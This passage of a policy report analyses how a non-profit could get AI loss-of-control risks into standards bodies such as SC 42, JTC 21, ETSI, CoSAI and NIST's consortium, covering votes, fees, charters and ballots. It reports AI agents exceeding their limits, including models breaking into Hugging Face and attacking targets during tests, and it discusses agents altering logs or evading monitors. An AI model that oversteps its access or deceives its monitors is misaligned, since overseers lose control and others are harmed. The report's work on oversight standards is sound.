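Roberts and Ziosi considered three responses. Newer consortia could replace the formal bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for internet standards. But companies already wanted internet standards, whereas they may need pressure to adopt standards that limit harm, which formal bodies can supply through their links to governments and certifiers. Formal bodies could instead speed up, but this would weaken the consensus that gives their work its standing, and they would still be slower than a consortium. Roberts and Ziosi prefer the third response, which is to divide the work. Formal bodies would standardise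 "trailing-edge" issues, where good practice is well established, mostly through rules for process and management. Partner institutions would write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" issues. For example, a formal standard might require a company to evaluate its model, and MLCommons might supply the benchmark.

Roberts and Ziosi did not design the fairness case to represent every issue in advanced AI, but its findings on speed and participation should apply to loss of control almost unchanged, because they concern the institutions rather than the risk. The finding on adoption probably applies too, since containing an agent costs its developer money and much of the benefit goes to other people. Developers still have some reason of their own to act, because they can be sued, as OpenAI was by an advocacy group over the Hugging Face break-in.

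The problem of conflicting values applies least to security risks. People disagree about what a fair hiring model would do, but hardly anyone thinks an AI agent should break into another company's servers. People would still dispute how likely such break-ins are and how much developers should spend to prevent them. Those disputes are partly about values too, but settling them doesn't require a committee to reconcile different countries' equality laws.

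Some safeguards against loss of control are familiar engineering, such as restricting a system's permissions, keeping logs and providing a way to shut it down. ETSI already has requirements for some of these. Testing whether a model hides its intentions from its monitors is much newer. On Roberts and Ziosi's advice, a formal body could write standards for the familiar safeguards now and leave the tests to others.

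The drawback is that good practice may become established only after something has gone badly wrong. If a standard on bias comes late, people are harmed in the meantime, but regulators can find and correct much of that harm afterwards. They may not be able to do so after a serious loss of control. This is a reason to ask formal bodies early for a general duty to test for evasion, even if the standard has to refer to someone else's methods.

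### The plan for AI safety institutes

In 2024 some researchers hoped that governments' AI safety institutes would take on the leading-edge standards work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that the institutes had an unusual combination of technical staff, government authority and international contacts. By August 2024, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had institutes, and the EU's AI Office did similar work.

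The paper compared three groups of countries that might set standards together, and scored each for responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. The signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety by the EU and ten mostly like-minded countries, scored high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. The paper described this group as best suited to standards such as safety thresholds for frontier models. A group built around the United States and China scored high on expertise and medium on responsiveness and legitimacy, and might agree on plans for responding to incidents. A global group with SC 42's membership scored high on legitimacy but low on responsiveness and expertise. The paper's scores are judgments, not measurements, but they match what Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said about speed.

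The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the US Commerce Department turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Roberts and Ziosi found in 2025 that the institutes were developing specifications for evaluating models but that their ties to SC 42 appeared weak. For the non-profit, an institute is a possible source of test methods and an ally with some authority, but it can't offer a vote because it is part of a government and has no members.

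### Who gets a vote

Only countries have votes in SC 42, so a company or charity cannot join as a voting member. Each country's national body casts its one vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) lists 45 P-members, which must vote, and 25 observers, although its summary gives the number of P-members as 40. Anyone who wants to influence a country's vote has to join the national committee that prepares that country's position.

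In the United States that committee is INCITS/Artificial Intelligence. A 2024 list of participants on INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page is mostly companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple and Nvidia, along with several federal agencies and a few universities. It also includes the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports research on threats to humanity's survival. So a group concerned about loss of control can take part in the committee, at least in the United States.

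Giving each country one vote favours multinationals over small organisations. A company with offices in seven countries may be able to join seven national committees, while a small charity can usually join only one. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that experts from one company would defend each other's comments while representing different countries.

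JTC 21 also relies on national votes. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers in European standards, but none of the four has a vote there. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) points out that anyone may take part through a national body.

Working groups write the drafts in both committees, so a person with no vote can still propose text that others later vote on. In JTC 21's working groups, experts speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries, and try to reach consensus.

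ETSI is different because organisations join it directly. Under ETSI's *Contribution classes*, fees and votes both rise with a company's turnover in information and communications technology. Small companies, associations and universities get three votes each. A company with more than €8 billion in relevant turnover gets 29 votes and pays €162,450 a year. Ten small members voting together could outvote such a company by 30 to 29. The largest companies also pay more per vote, about €5,600 compared with €2,100 for an ordinary association. A company can enrol its subsidiaries as extra members, but this brings no extra votes.

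However, national delegations vote on European Standards such as EN 304 223, so the non-profit would need support in national bodies as well as inside ETSI. A delegation may vote only if its country's government, or another full member in the same category, pays a contribution based on GDP. Organisations outside Europe can join as associate members, with votes and access to technical groups. Observers get neither and cannot see drafts.

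OASIS, which hosts the Coalition for Secure AI, has the simplest arrangement. According to OASIS's *Join an Open Project*, each sponsor of a project may hold a voting seat on the project's governing board once it signs a licence agreement covering its contributions. A sponsor that doesn't sign gets publicity but no seat. Sponsors also choose the technical steering committee and decide which documents to put forward as OASIS standards. Organisations that don't pay can still contribute. When OASIS introduced open projects in 2018, it said that anyone could take part in the work.

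The Frontier Model Forum would turn the non-profit away. Its *Membership* page requires members to show that they have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. They must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, have review processes that could delay or stop a release, and fund the Forum's work for at least three years. Member companies fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board.

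A company somewhat behind the leaders can pass the Frontier Model Forum's capability test, because the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. An organization without such a model or the means to deploy it can't join, however much safety expertise it has. This restriction helps members speak frankly about sensitive matters. It also means that only the companies whose conduct the Forum's guidance covers have a say in governing the Forum, so an outsider's best hope of influencing it is to persuade a member.

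Liaison status lets an organization take part in a committee's work without being a full member. In 2024 SC 42 gave MLCommons a "Category A" liaison, which covers all of the committee's work, and appointed five people to represent SC 42 at MLCommons, one of them provisionally. The SC 42 business plan lists more than 70 liaisons, 17 of them in Category A. SC 42 also uses liaisons to learn what standards other fields need. MLCommons has no vote, but it has benchmarks that a committee might want to cite, which could give it more influence over some clauses than many countries have. A group concerned with evasion would need a tested method for detecting it, not just an opinion about it, to be in a similar position.

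### What a seat costs

For a small organisation, staff time usually costs more than fees. The estimates below assume that one employee spends five hours a week on the work for 48 weeks, at 60 dollars or euros an hour. They also assume two trips a year, at €1,500 each for ETSI and $3,000 each for SC 42's plenaries, and that the coalition's members can do everything online. The fees come from the bodies' price lists, but the travel and time figures are illustrative.

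| Body | Annual fee | Travel | Staff time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | $1,300 to $2,600 | None | $14,400 | $15,700 to $17,000 |
| ETSI | €6,300 | €3,000 | €14,400 | €23,700 |
| INCITS | Up to $8,500 | $6,000 | $14,400 | Up to $28,900 |

CoSAI charges $2,600 to sponsors with fewer than ten employees and $70,000 to "premier" sponsors, according to its *join us* page. The OASIS price list for open projects includes a $1,300 rate for non-profit trade associations and academic bodies, so a charity should ask whether it qualifies. To join one of OASIS's ordinary technical committees instead, the same kinds of organisation pay $1,800 and others with fewer than ten employees pay $5,300, according to *Join a Technical Committee*.

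ETSI charges associations €6,300 a year. Non-profit associations that represent end consumers pay €2,100, which would lower the total to €19,500, but a group that works on AI safety in general may not qualify. ETSI initially invoices only a quarter of the annual fee if the application arrives between September and the end of November and members approve it in that year's last poll.

The INCITS figure is the least certain because it comes from *DPP Membership Fees*, INCITS's fee list for a different group. The $8,500 on that list is the rate for companies with annual revenue above $10 million. A small non-profit would probably pay less for the AI committee, but would need a quote to confirm. It could also avoid the travel costs by attending SC 42's plenaries online, as about half the participants do.

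Five hours a week is enough to follow a project and comment on drafts, but probably not to lead one. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) described taking part in meetings and consolidating everyone's feedback as a full-time job. At 40 hours a week, the cost of staff time in the table would rise from $14,400 to $115,200, and the choice of body would hardly affect the total. EU grants are a rough guide to the cost of sustained work. The European Commission says they average €366,000 a year for ETUC and €1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC, though these sums cover standards on all subjects, not only AI.

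With about $16,000 to spend, the non-profit would do best to start with the coalition, where it could have its own seat on the governing board within months. ETSI looks better for a non-profit with more money and patience, because members could build on the binding provisions in its baseline standard. SC 42 makes the most sense for a group whose national committee is small or sympathetic, since every country's vote counts equally there.

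### Who takes part

Critics often say that technology companies dominate AI standards, but this is hard to check because the European bodies do not publish JTC 21's membership. The European Commission says that it has no official statistics either, and that even the platform JTC 21's members use shows only which national body appointed each expert.

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that it had found 143 apparent members of JTC 21. It searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee or whom others described as members, and added a few from sources such as conference profiles. This method misses anyone whose membership isn't mentioned online, and the Observatory could not confirm every claim. The Commission put the total at more than 200.

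A newer count gives a different impression. In March 2025 a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire, and the European Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gives no response rate, and people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to reply.

ETSI (2024) counts organisations instead of people, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

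| Group | Date and method | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, counted by Corporate Europe Observatory | January 2025, online profiles | 143 people: 55% from corporations and consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society |
| JTC 21, reported by the European Commission | March 2025, questionnaire | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |
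| UK national AI committee, counted by Corporate Europe Observatory | January 2025, published information | 89 members: over half from industry, about a fifth academics, two from civil society |
| French national AI committee, counted by Corporate Europe Observatory | January 2025, published information | Over half from industry, 18% academics and researchers, 4% from civil society |
| Dutch national AI committee, counted by Corporate Europe Observatory | January 2025, published list | 52 members, 30 of them from industry |
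| ETSI, all subjects | August 2024, own figures | 946 organisations: 23% small firms, 15% universities and researchers |

The two counts of JTC 21 may not conflict as much as they seem to. Corporate Europe Observatory's 55% consists of 54 people from corporations and 24 from consultancies. Without the consultants, the corporate share is 38%. If the questionnaire let consultants describe themselves as independent, both counts could be roughly right. Whether consultants are independent depends on who their clients are, and they don't have to disclose that publicly.

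Both counts show a large industry presence, which the Commission defends on the grounds that companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. That is a good argument for including companies on the committee, but not for any particular number of them.

The national figures are more worrying for civil society, because national bodies cast the votes and two members out of 89 is not many. But membership lists can exaggerate how many people do the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow its work and at most five write the standards. In a group that small, one diligent person from a charity or from Microsoft could have a lot of influence.

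A survey that counts each participant once also leaves out which posts they hold. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations to JTC 21, although they must present the position their national committee has agreed. Meanwhile, a small-business organisation leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

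A count by country is also a poor guide to commercial interests, because people may work for companies based elsewhere. The SC 42 business plan lists the committee's chair, Wael Diab, under the United States, but according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the chair was a vice president of the research and development arm of Huawei, a Chinese company. This affiliation is not evidence of how Diab runs meetings.

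A large share of the seats doesn't guarantee the result either. An expert on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies pushed hard to make ISO/IEC 42001 the European standard on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the text for SC 42. Other members objected that the standard dealt with organisations, whereas the AI Act deals with products, and JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission also ruled it unsuitable. But the dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay.

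In a similar case in October 2024, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia objected to balloting an SC 42 project on the quality of generative AI's output, but the committee's resolutions show that it sent the project to a ballot anyway. Any influence American companies had over the US position was not enough to stop the proposal at that stage.

Research on web standards supports the same caution. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) found that, as of July 2024, 20 organisations supplied half the representatives in the World Wide Web Consortium's chartered groups. Google alone had 693. But the paper also analysed who works on which topics and concluded that there was still room for smaller participants. The legal scholars Yeung and Shaw are more concerned about Europe. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence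 by industry players, experts warn*, they argue that well-resourced companies can shape standards to suit themselves, and that the Commission should preside over the politically contentious ones. Their argument is about what the process allows, and a count of seats can't show how often companies shape standards this way.

The label "industry" is especially crude for loss of control, because it covers both companies that build frontier models and companies that buy them, such as hospital suppliers and carmakers. Buyers might welcome a strict duty on developers to contain their agents, since they would otherwise bear some of the damage. More than half of the corporate representatives whom Corporate Europe Observatory found on JTC 21 came from European companies, in fields as varied as telecoms and medical devices. They may not all want what OpenAI or Google wants, so a non-profit looking for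 votes might do well to start with them.

Comparing successive drafts with the comments that led to each change, and with the commenters' names and employers, would give better evidence of influence. Outsiders can rarely do this because JTC 21's working documents are confidential. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, and the inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested ways for it to press the standards bodies for more openness. Unless those bodies agree, outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a clause on loss of control disappeared because a company opposed it or because nobody had time to defend it.

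## Changing what an industry coalition covers

When a non-profit pays for a seat in an industry coalition, the coalition's scope is already set. Countries don't vote in these coalitions. The founders draft a charter, a governing board decides which projects to run, and a technical committee usually checks the results. How much a new member can change the scope depends on the coalition's rules, and some coalitions publish very few of them.

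The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an open project of OASIS and has to follow OASIS procedures. Under OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022), even a single sponsor can found a project if its dues reach a minimum and at least one technical contributor signs up. The founders submit a charter with a statement of purpose and a scope, an OASIS administrator decides whether to approve it, and OASIS then notifies the public. Google wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that it had worked for about a year to bring the group together. OASIS (2024) named 14 founding sponsors at the launch. Later members, such as Meta, which CoSAI (2026) welcomed in February, joined under the existing scope.

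### Who decides what in CoSAI

CoSAI's governing board makes the final decision on almost everything. Each sponsor may appoint one voting member, however much it pays, and the technical steering committee sends one more. The board normally decides by consensus and needs a formal vote only for certain decisions.

Money matters more on the technical committee. The governance document of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2024), which the board updated in October 2025, allows every premier or founding sponsor to appoint a member, but not smaller sponsors that joined later. The board also appoints at least two members from organisations that are not sponsors, and can appoint more as long as there is no more than one for each active workstream. CoSAI has appointed seats for academic, non-profit and government bodies.

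If the non-profit pays, it gets a vote on the board but no claim to a technical seat. If it doesn't pay, it can ask the board for a technical seat, and the technical committee must choose its representative on the board from among the non-sponsors. A group with real expertise could therefore vote in both places without paying, if it won over the board and then its colleagues on the committee. OWASP would be an obvious ally because its list of agent risks includes concealment and, according to CoSAI's July review, it has joined the technical committee.

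Anyone who wants a new workstream has to persuade the board, which sets the workstream's scope and general aims. The technical committee then draws up a roadmap and picks the leaders, who don't have to work for a sponsor. Contributors to an existing workstream can also ask the technical committee to change its scope or its planned documents. CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk* (2025) announced the first added workstream, on AI agents, in June 2025, less than a year after the coalition launched. Its brief includes updating threat models and "other agent integration and use based needs", which is broad enough to cover a good deal about human oversight.

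Anyone who signs a licence agreement can contribute text. Most drafting uses lazy consensus, meaning a change goes through unless somebody objects. Anyone proposing a major change should allow at least seven working days for comments.

Publishing a finished document takes longer. The workstream's leaders ask the technical committee and the board for a five-day review, the technical committee votes, and the board then spends three to five days checking for consensus. OASIS also requires 14 days' notice to all contributors before the board starts to decide.

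| Decision | Who decides | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Start a workstream | Board | Consensus |
| Change a draft | Workstream | No objections |
| Publish guidance | Technical committee, then board | More than half of the technical committee's voting members, then consensus on the board |
| Add a planned document to the charter | Board | More than half of all voting members, and the document must fit the scope |
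| Clarify or narrow the scope | Board | Two-thirds of voting members in favour and no more than a quarter against |
| Approve a specification | Board | Two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against |
| Broaden the scope | Nobody | The rules don't allow it |

### Why the charter can shrink but not grow

The board can amend CoSAI's scope only to narrow it or to remove an ambiguity. Either change needs at least two-thirds of the voting members in favour and no more than a quarter against (OASIS, *Special Majority*). OASIS's *Approve clarified charter* (2021) describes a ballot in which a committee with 17 voting members needed at least 12 votes in favour and no more than four against.

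CoSAI had 45 partner organisations in mid-2025. If each had held a board seat, the board would have had 46 voters, including the technical committee's representative. An amendment would have needed 31 votes in favour, and either 12 votes against or 16 members not voting could have blocked it.

Under these rules, CoSAI's members can't add the excluded topics by amendment, because that would broaden the scope. The exclusions are therefore firmer than the mild wording "does not envision" suggests.

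Loss of control is in a better position because the charter doesn't address it. The board could add a sentence confirming that security risks include an agent that exceeds its limits without any attacker. Supporters would call this a clarification, but opponents would have a reasonable case that it broadens the scope, since every example in the charter involves an adversary.

Ordinary OASIS technical committees need the same two-thirds majority to clarify a charter. A committee that wants a wider scope normally has to recharter, which repeats much of the work of setting up a committee. The open project rules have no equivalent to rechartering. People who wanted CoSAI to cover an excluded risk would have to start another project with its own charter or persuade OASIS to change its rules. Rule changes apply to existing projects as soon as OASIS adopts them.

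Patents are probably the main reason for this strictness. A contributor to an open project promises not to enforce patents that others must use to implement its contribution. A board member makes the same promise for every specification the board approves within the charter's scope, even if it contributed nothing to the text.

A company on the board might hold patents on detecting when a model deceives its monitors, and might have joined on the understanding that CoSAI would write about stolen models and poisoned data. If the other members could widen the scope by a vote and then approve a specification on deceptive models, the company could no longer enforce those patents against anyone who followed the specification. It could avoid this by leaving the board, but only within seven days of the board approving the draft.

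Even a permitted clarification could worry a company's patent lawyers, because it settles what the company has promised. A cautious company might therefore not vote. Since the amendment needs approval from two-thirds of all voting members, not voting hurts its chances almost as much as voting against it.

Under the OASIS rules, however, the scope limits only what CoSAI's board can approve on the way to a formal standard. The board can publish anything else the project produces as an official release. The papers that CoSAI listed in July look like guidance that could be released this way. This may help explain how the Risk Map could include a phishing example even though the charter excludes phishing content.

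The charter therefore matters most to someone who wants a specification. CoSAI could submit a specification for approval as an OASIS standard after receiving three statements from organisations that use it. Someone who only wants good published advice on loss of control doesn't need to amend the charter.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with much less paperwork on 27 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) reports nearly 40 member companies, including Microsoft and Cisco but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which had all been founding sponsors of CoSAI.

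The alliance grew fast, and SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported on 4 August that it had more than 120 member organisations. Amazon was contributing software by then, but the three absent developers still had not joined.

The Open Secure AI Alliance now presents itself as a project of the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts many large open-source projects. Its home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, carries the foundation's branding and sends new members to the foundation's enrolment system. In early September 2026, the page listed no charter, governing board or voting rules. The alliance publishes proposals and takes comments on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but the page doesn't explain who decides whether to accept a comment. It also lists no exclusions and gives proposers no obvious way to appeal.

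The home page does give a fair idea of what the alliance wants to cover. It describes an agent as a whole system, made up of a model, the software that lets it act, and the guardrails around it. The planned defences include:

- checking an agent's identity and applying rules, budgets and approvals
- blocking or limiting actions at the system they would affect
- isolating an agent, removing its access, stopping it and reversing what it did.

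The last two would work against an agent that exceeds its limits, whatever the reason. They resemble the safeguards an operator would want against loss of control, although the alliance calls them security measures.

The Open Secure AI Alliance's first proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led in drafting. SAFE is closer to a reporting scheme than to the guidelines for safer deployment described in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (Kerravala, 2026). Organisations would confidentially report security incidents, agent misbehaviour and near misses. The alliance would warn affected parties, look for controls that keep failing, and base its recommendations on what it found.

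"Agent misbehavior" is useful wording for anyone worried about loss of control, because it doesn't require an attacker. It would cover the break-in at Hugging Face and the case that Anthropic disclosed on 31 July, in which three of its models attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. It is less clear whether SAFE would cover a criminal's use of a model that works as designed.

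By the grades used earlier, SAFE names loss of control but requires nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose reports would have been the most valuable that summer, were not members. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, told Muncaster that the leading model developers needed to take part and that the industry needed agreed rules on liability when an agent exceeds its scope. A confidential exchange would not bring in those developers or set those rules, although its evidence could help someone write them.

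The alliance also has a political purpose, which limits what it is likely to take up. Kelley (2026) reports in *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance* that the alliance hopes to strengthen industry support for continued access to open-source models. Gene Moody of the security company Action1 pointed out to Muncaster that people who run such models on their own hardware can remove the safety controls. That is a serious problem for preventing misuse. Holding back the most dangerous open models would address it directly, but to propose this, the alliance's members would have to argue against one of their reasons for joining.

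### The NIST consortium without "safety" in its name

A government agency that runs a consortium can change the consortium's scope without a vote. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did this in May 2026, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. The group had brought together more than 280 organisations. NIST (2026) announced in the government gazette that it was also "revising the scope" of the research, and that existing members might have to sign amended agreements.

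The consortium's stated purpose changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026. In the founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST sought methods for developing safe and trustworthy AI, particularly the most capable models. The planned work included evaluating capabilities that could cause harm and developing guidance on red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In 2026 NIST emphasized measurement, innovation and adoption, and added the goal of promoting American AI technology.

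According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, "much" of the consortium's earlier work will continue, and NIST expected activity to resume in earnest in August 2026. Of the six task groups, one is restarting earlier work on chemical and biological security. Another deals with problems in language models for intelligence analysis, such as false information, leaks of sensitive data and vulnerability to attack. The others cover testing, measurement and documentation. FedScoop also reported that the consortium would keep some of its previous work but change its scope, and described this as part of a wider shift under President Trump.

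The coalition changed more than its name, but the effect differs by risk. Biological misuse still has its own group. There is no separate group for offensive hacking by AI systems, although the founding notice's focus on dangerous capabilities would have covered it. Loss of control had no explicit place in the 2023 notice either, but someone could have proposed it under the general commitment to safety, which is now gone.

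The page for new applicants changed again in October. NIST now asks for help measuring "super intelligence", a term that it doesn't define there and that replaces "AI" almost everywhere on the page. The wording reads like the result of a search-and-replace, so it may not reflect more interest in frontier models. The list of expertise that members can offer is more informative. Compared with the 2023 list, it omits AI safety, red-teaming and fairness, and adds security vulnerabilities.

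The consortium could still be useful to the non-profit. One task group writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing AI systems, which NIST passes on to private standards bodies. A method for testing whether monitors catch a misbehaving agent could fit there without anyone having to mention safety. But NIST allows members to make only a fixed public statement about the consortium and expects them to clear opinion articles in advance. A group that also campaigns on AI risk might find these rules hard to accept.

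### Three ways to bring in a new risk

Amending the charter is the most direct way to get a risk covered, but in CoSAI it is usually the worst place to start. An amendment can't help with an excluded risk. Clarifying the charter on loss of control would give later authors a clear basis for covering it, but a determined minority could block the change.

The ballot could also backfire. Once the board agrees that the charter is ambiguous, a member can propose a sentence limiting the scope to risks that involve an attacker, and OASIS allows that change by the same majority. If it passed, the charter would exclude other risks, which the non-profit could have argued the old wording allowed. The non-profit should therefore make sure it has the votes before raising the subject.

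Opening a workstream under the existing wording requires only board consensus, and the workstream on agents is a good precedent. A workstream can still fail after approval if volunteers don't turn up, or if the technical committee sets a roadmap that puts familiar problems like stolen credentials first. CoSAI's planned work on responsible scaling policies may have stalled in a similar way. A special interest group within the agent workstream would need fewer people and be easier to start, and CoSAI already has several such groups, but other members could ignore it more easily.

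The non-profit could instead contribute text that treats the risk as a matter of security controls. CoSAI's principles already recommend using AI systems to monitor agents, so a contributor could propose two additions to the guidance:

- Store an agent's logs where the agent cannot alter them.
- Test whether the monitors still detect forbidden actions when the agent has been instructed to hide them.

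Readers can accept both sentences without believing that a model might deceive anyone on its own initiative. Security engineers already protect logs from intruders and test alarms by trying to get past them. The same measures would help if the agent itself tried to alter the logs or evade the alarms.

With this approach, people may accept the control but forget the reason for it. An editor could shorten the second sentence to "test monitors against attackers", which would remove the case the non-profit cared about while looking like a harmless edit. The advice might also reach only companies that deploy agents, although the model's developer is better placed to run the test. To guard against both problems, the contributor should give the reason in the text, use an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in as the example, and state which company has to act.

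The non-profit's best first step is to contribute text. This requires only staff time, and if other contributors use the text, the non-profit will have allies when it asks for a workstream. A charter clarification is worth seeking only if CoSAI wants to turn the guidance into a specification, or if someone argues that the work is out of scope.

None of this works well for malware generation. The board could publish a paper on it as a release, but members could fairly object that the charter leaves the topic out, and the paper could never become a CoSAI specification. Someone whose main concern is misuse would do better to take that concern to another body.

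## Getting a new project approved by a formal ballot

In ISO and IEC committees, countries vote on a project before official work on it begins. The proposers have to settle the scope first and then defend it to dozens of national bodies, most of which had no part in drafting it. This is harder than opening a workstream in the Coalition for Secure AI, which requires only the board's consensus. But a project that passes has a leader, a timetable and several countries that have promised experts.

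The non-profit that wants developers to test whether their models evade oversight can't submit a proposal to SC 42 directly. National bodies, the committee itself, its secretariat and some liaison organisations can, so the non-profit needs an ally on a national committee or in one of SC 42's working groups.

### The proposal form

Proposers fill in Form 4. Its most important parts are the title, the scope, and the "purpose and justification" section. Proposers also choose a type of document and a timetable, name a project leader, list the related standards, and explain how the work would affect large and small companies, governments, consumers and workers. They can attach anything from an outline to a complete draft. ISO warns on the form that proposals without adequate justification "risk rejection or referral to the originator".

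Since October 2026, ISO has required new proposals to fit the committee's strategic business plan, and proposers must explain any departure from it (ISO, 2026). A departure doesn't prevent approval, and ISO says it may even point to something new and worthwhile. Still, an opponent of a loss-of-control project could now object that it isn't in SC 42's plan, so the proposer should read the plan first and have an answer ready.

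It would be better to get the subject into the plans before proposing a project. In May 2026, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), SC 42's parent committee, decided to survey national bodies and its own groups about future work. Suggesting a topic in such a survey takes far less effort than preparing a Form 4.

### The proposal on generative AI risks

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024) is a useful example of a completed form. It proposed a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 25568, on systems that produce text, images and other content. The proposed project leader was Qing An of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company.

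The scope paragraph is short. The document would give guidance on three things:

- the objectives of generative AI systems "when identifying risks"
- the sources of risk, and who faces the risks, throughout a system's life cycle
- how to analyse, treat and control the risks.

It names no particular risk, but the justification lists nine. One is that easy access to knowledge might help malicious users cause harm without specialised training, for example with malware or "CBRN knowledge" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Others include hallucination, leaks of sensitive information, copyright infringement, and people relying on a system so heavily that it can manipulate them. The proposers also mention a benefit for five of the nine. For instance, easy access to knowledge makes researchers more productive. Including benefits probably made the list easier to accept for a committee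 with many AI companies.

The proposers then had to show a gap in the existing standards. They conceded that ISO/IEC 23894 already covers the AI risk management process, but argued that it lacks objectives and risk sources for generative AI and doesn't explain in enough detail how to judge consequences and likelihood. They wrote that ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for AI systems but none for the risks of generative AI. They also found no ISO standard that identifies who should deal with these risks, and pointed out that it is inefficient to make a company responsible for risks at a stage where it can't control them.

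A list of 16 related documents follows, with a line on how the new document would relate to each. It would refer to ISO/IEC 27090 for security threats and to a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27091, for privacy. This avoids a dispute with SC 27, the security subcommittee, but means the new document would add little on security. The method is worth copying because committee members who have spent years on a risk management standard will more readily agree that it lacks detail than that it has failed.

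Loss of control is not among the nine risks. The closest is that faulty output might lead other software to take "harmful actions", and AI agents appear there only as an example of what generated content makes possible. But the scope is loose enough that an expert could add loss of control to the draft without changing the scope. An editor could also drop biological misuse, because the justification doesn't become part of the standard. A proposer who cares about a particular risk should name it in the scope.

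Voting on the proposal ran from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025. The proposers planned to start work five days later, and the last date in their timetable is 20 January 2027. In November 2025, ten months after voting closed, the third-party standards catalogue Genorma still listed *ISO/IEC NP TS 25568* as "New project ballot initiated". That looks more like an outdated entry than a stalled ballot, so it is poor evidence of whether the project passed. The prefix in ISO's own catalogue is a better guide, because "NP" marks a proposal and "AWI" an approved work item.

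### Counting the votes

SC 42's ballots on new projects last twelve weeks, during which each country's national committee agrees on a position. Some national bodies also consult the public. BSI, the British national body, posts proposals on its website for comment. It did so for a proposed framework for reporting AI incidents, which would include incidents that caused no harm and would not require proof that the AI system was the cause. Commenting is probably the cheapest way for a group that can't afford to join a committee to influence a country's vote.

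ISO and IEC have for some years set two conditions for approval:

1. At least two-thirds of the P-members voting yes or no must vote yes. Abstentions don't count.
2. Enough of the countries voting yes must also name an expert to work on the project. A committee with 17 or more P-members needs five such countries, and a smaller one needs four.

A country that votes no has to give its reasons, or its vote doesn't count either. The figures here come from the rules in use before 5 October 2026. ISO (2026) set that date for a single new edition of the Directives to replace the old text and its separate supplement for JTC 1. A proposer should check the new edition's clause on acceptance before relying on these figures.

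Suppose SC 42 has the 45 P-members listed in its business plan and votes on a project about loss of control. There are 24 yes votes and 9 no votes, while 10 members abstain and 2 don't reply. Only the 33 yes and no votes count. Two-thirds of 33 is 22, so the project meets the first condition with 24 yes votes, or 73%. If abstentions counted, the yes votes would be 24 out of 43, or 56%, and the project would fail.

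The project could still fail for lack of experts. If seven countries offered experts but three of them had abstained, only four would count, one short of the minimum of five. Specialists in loss of control probably work in few countries, so experts may be harder to find than votes. It would make sense to recruit the experts before submitting the form.

With 24 votes in favour, the project can pass with up to 12 against, since 24 is two-thirds of 36. Each vote against has to be matched by two in favour, so if a doubtful country agrees to abstain instead of voting no, the proposer needs two fewer supporters. If all 45 countries voted yes or no, 16 votes against would block the project.

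### The ballots of October 2024

At its October 2024 meeting in Versailles, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 agreed to send six proposals to ballot. Its resolutions record who objected to holding each ballot and who abstained.

| Subject of the proposal | Proposed editor's country | Objected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing machine learning models | China | UK, US | Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, Korea, Luxembourg, Sweden |
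| Removing personal identities from data used in machine learning | India | US | Brazil |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, UK, US | Brazil, Germany, Luxembourg |
| Template for documenting ethical implications | Korea | Germany, UK | Australia, Brazil |
| Framework for human-machine teaming | Japan | None | Brazil |
| Quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Germany, UK, US | Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg, Switzerland |

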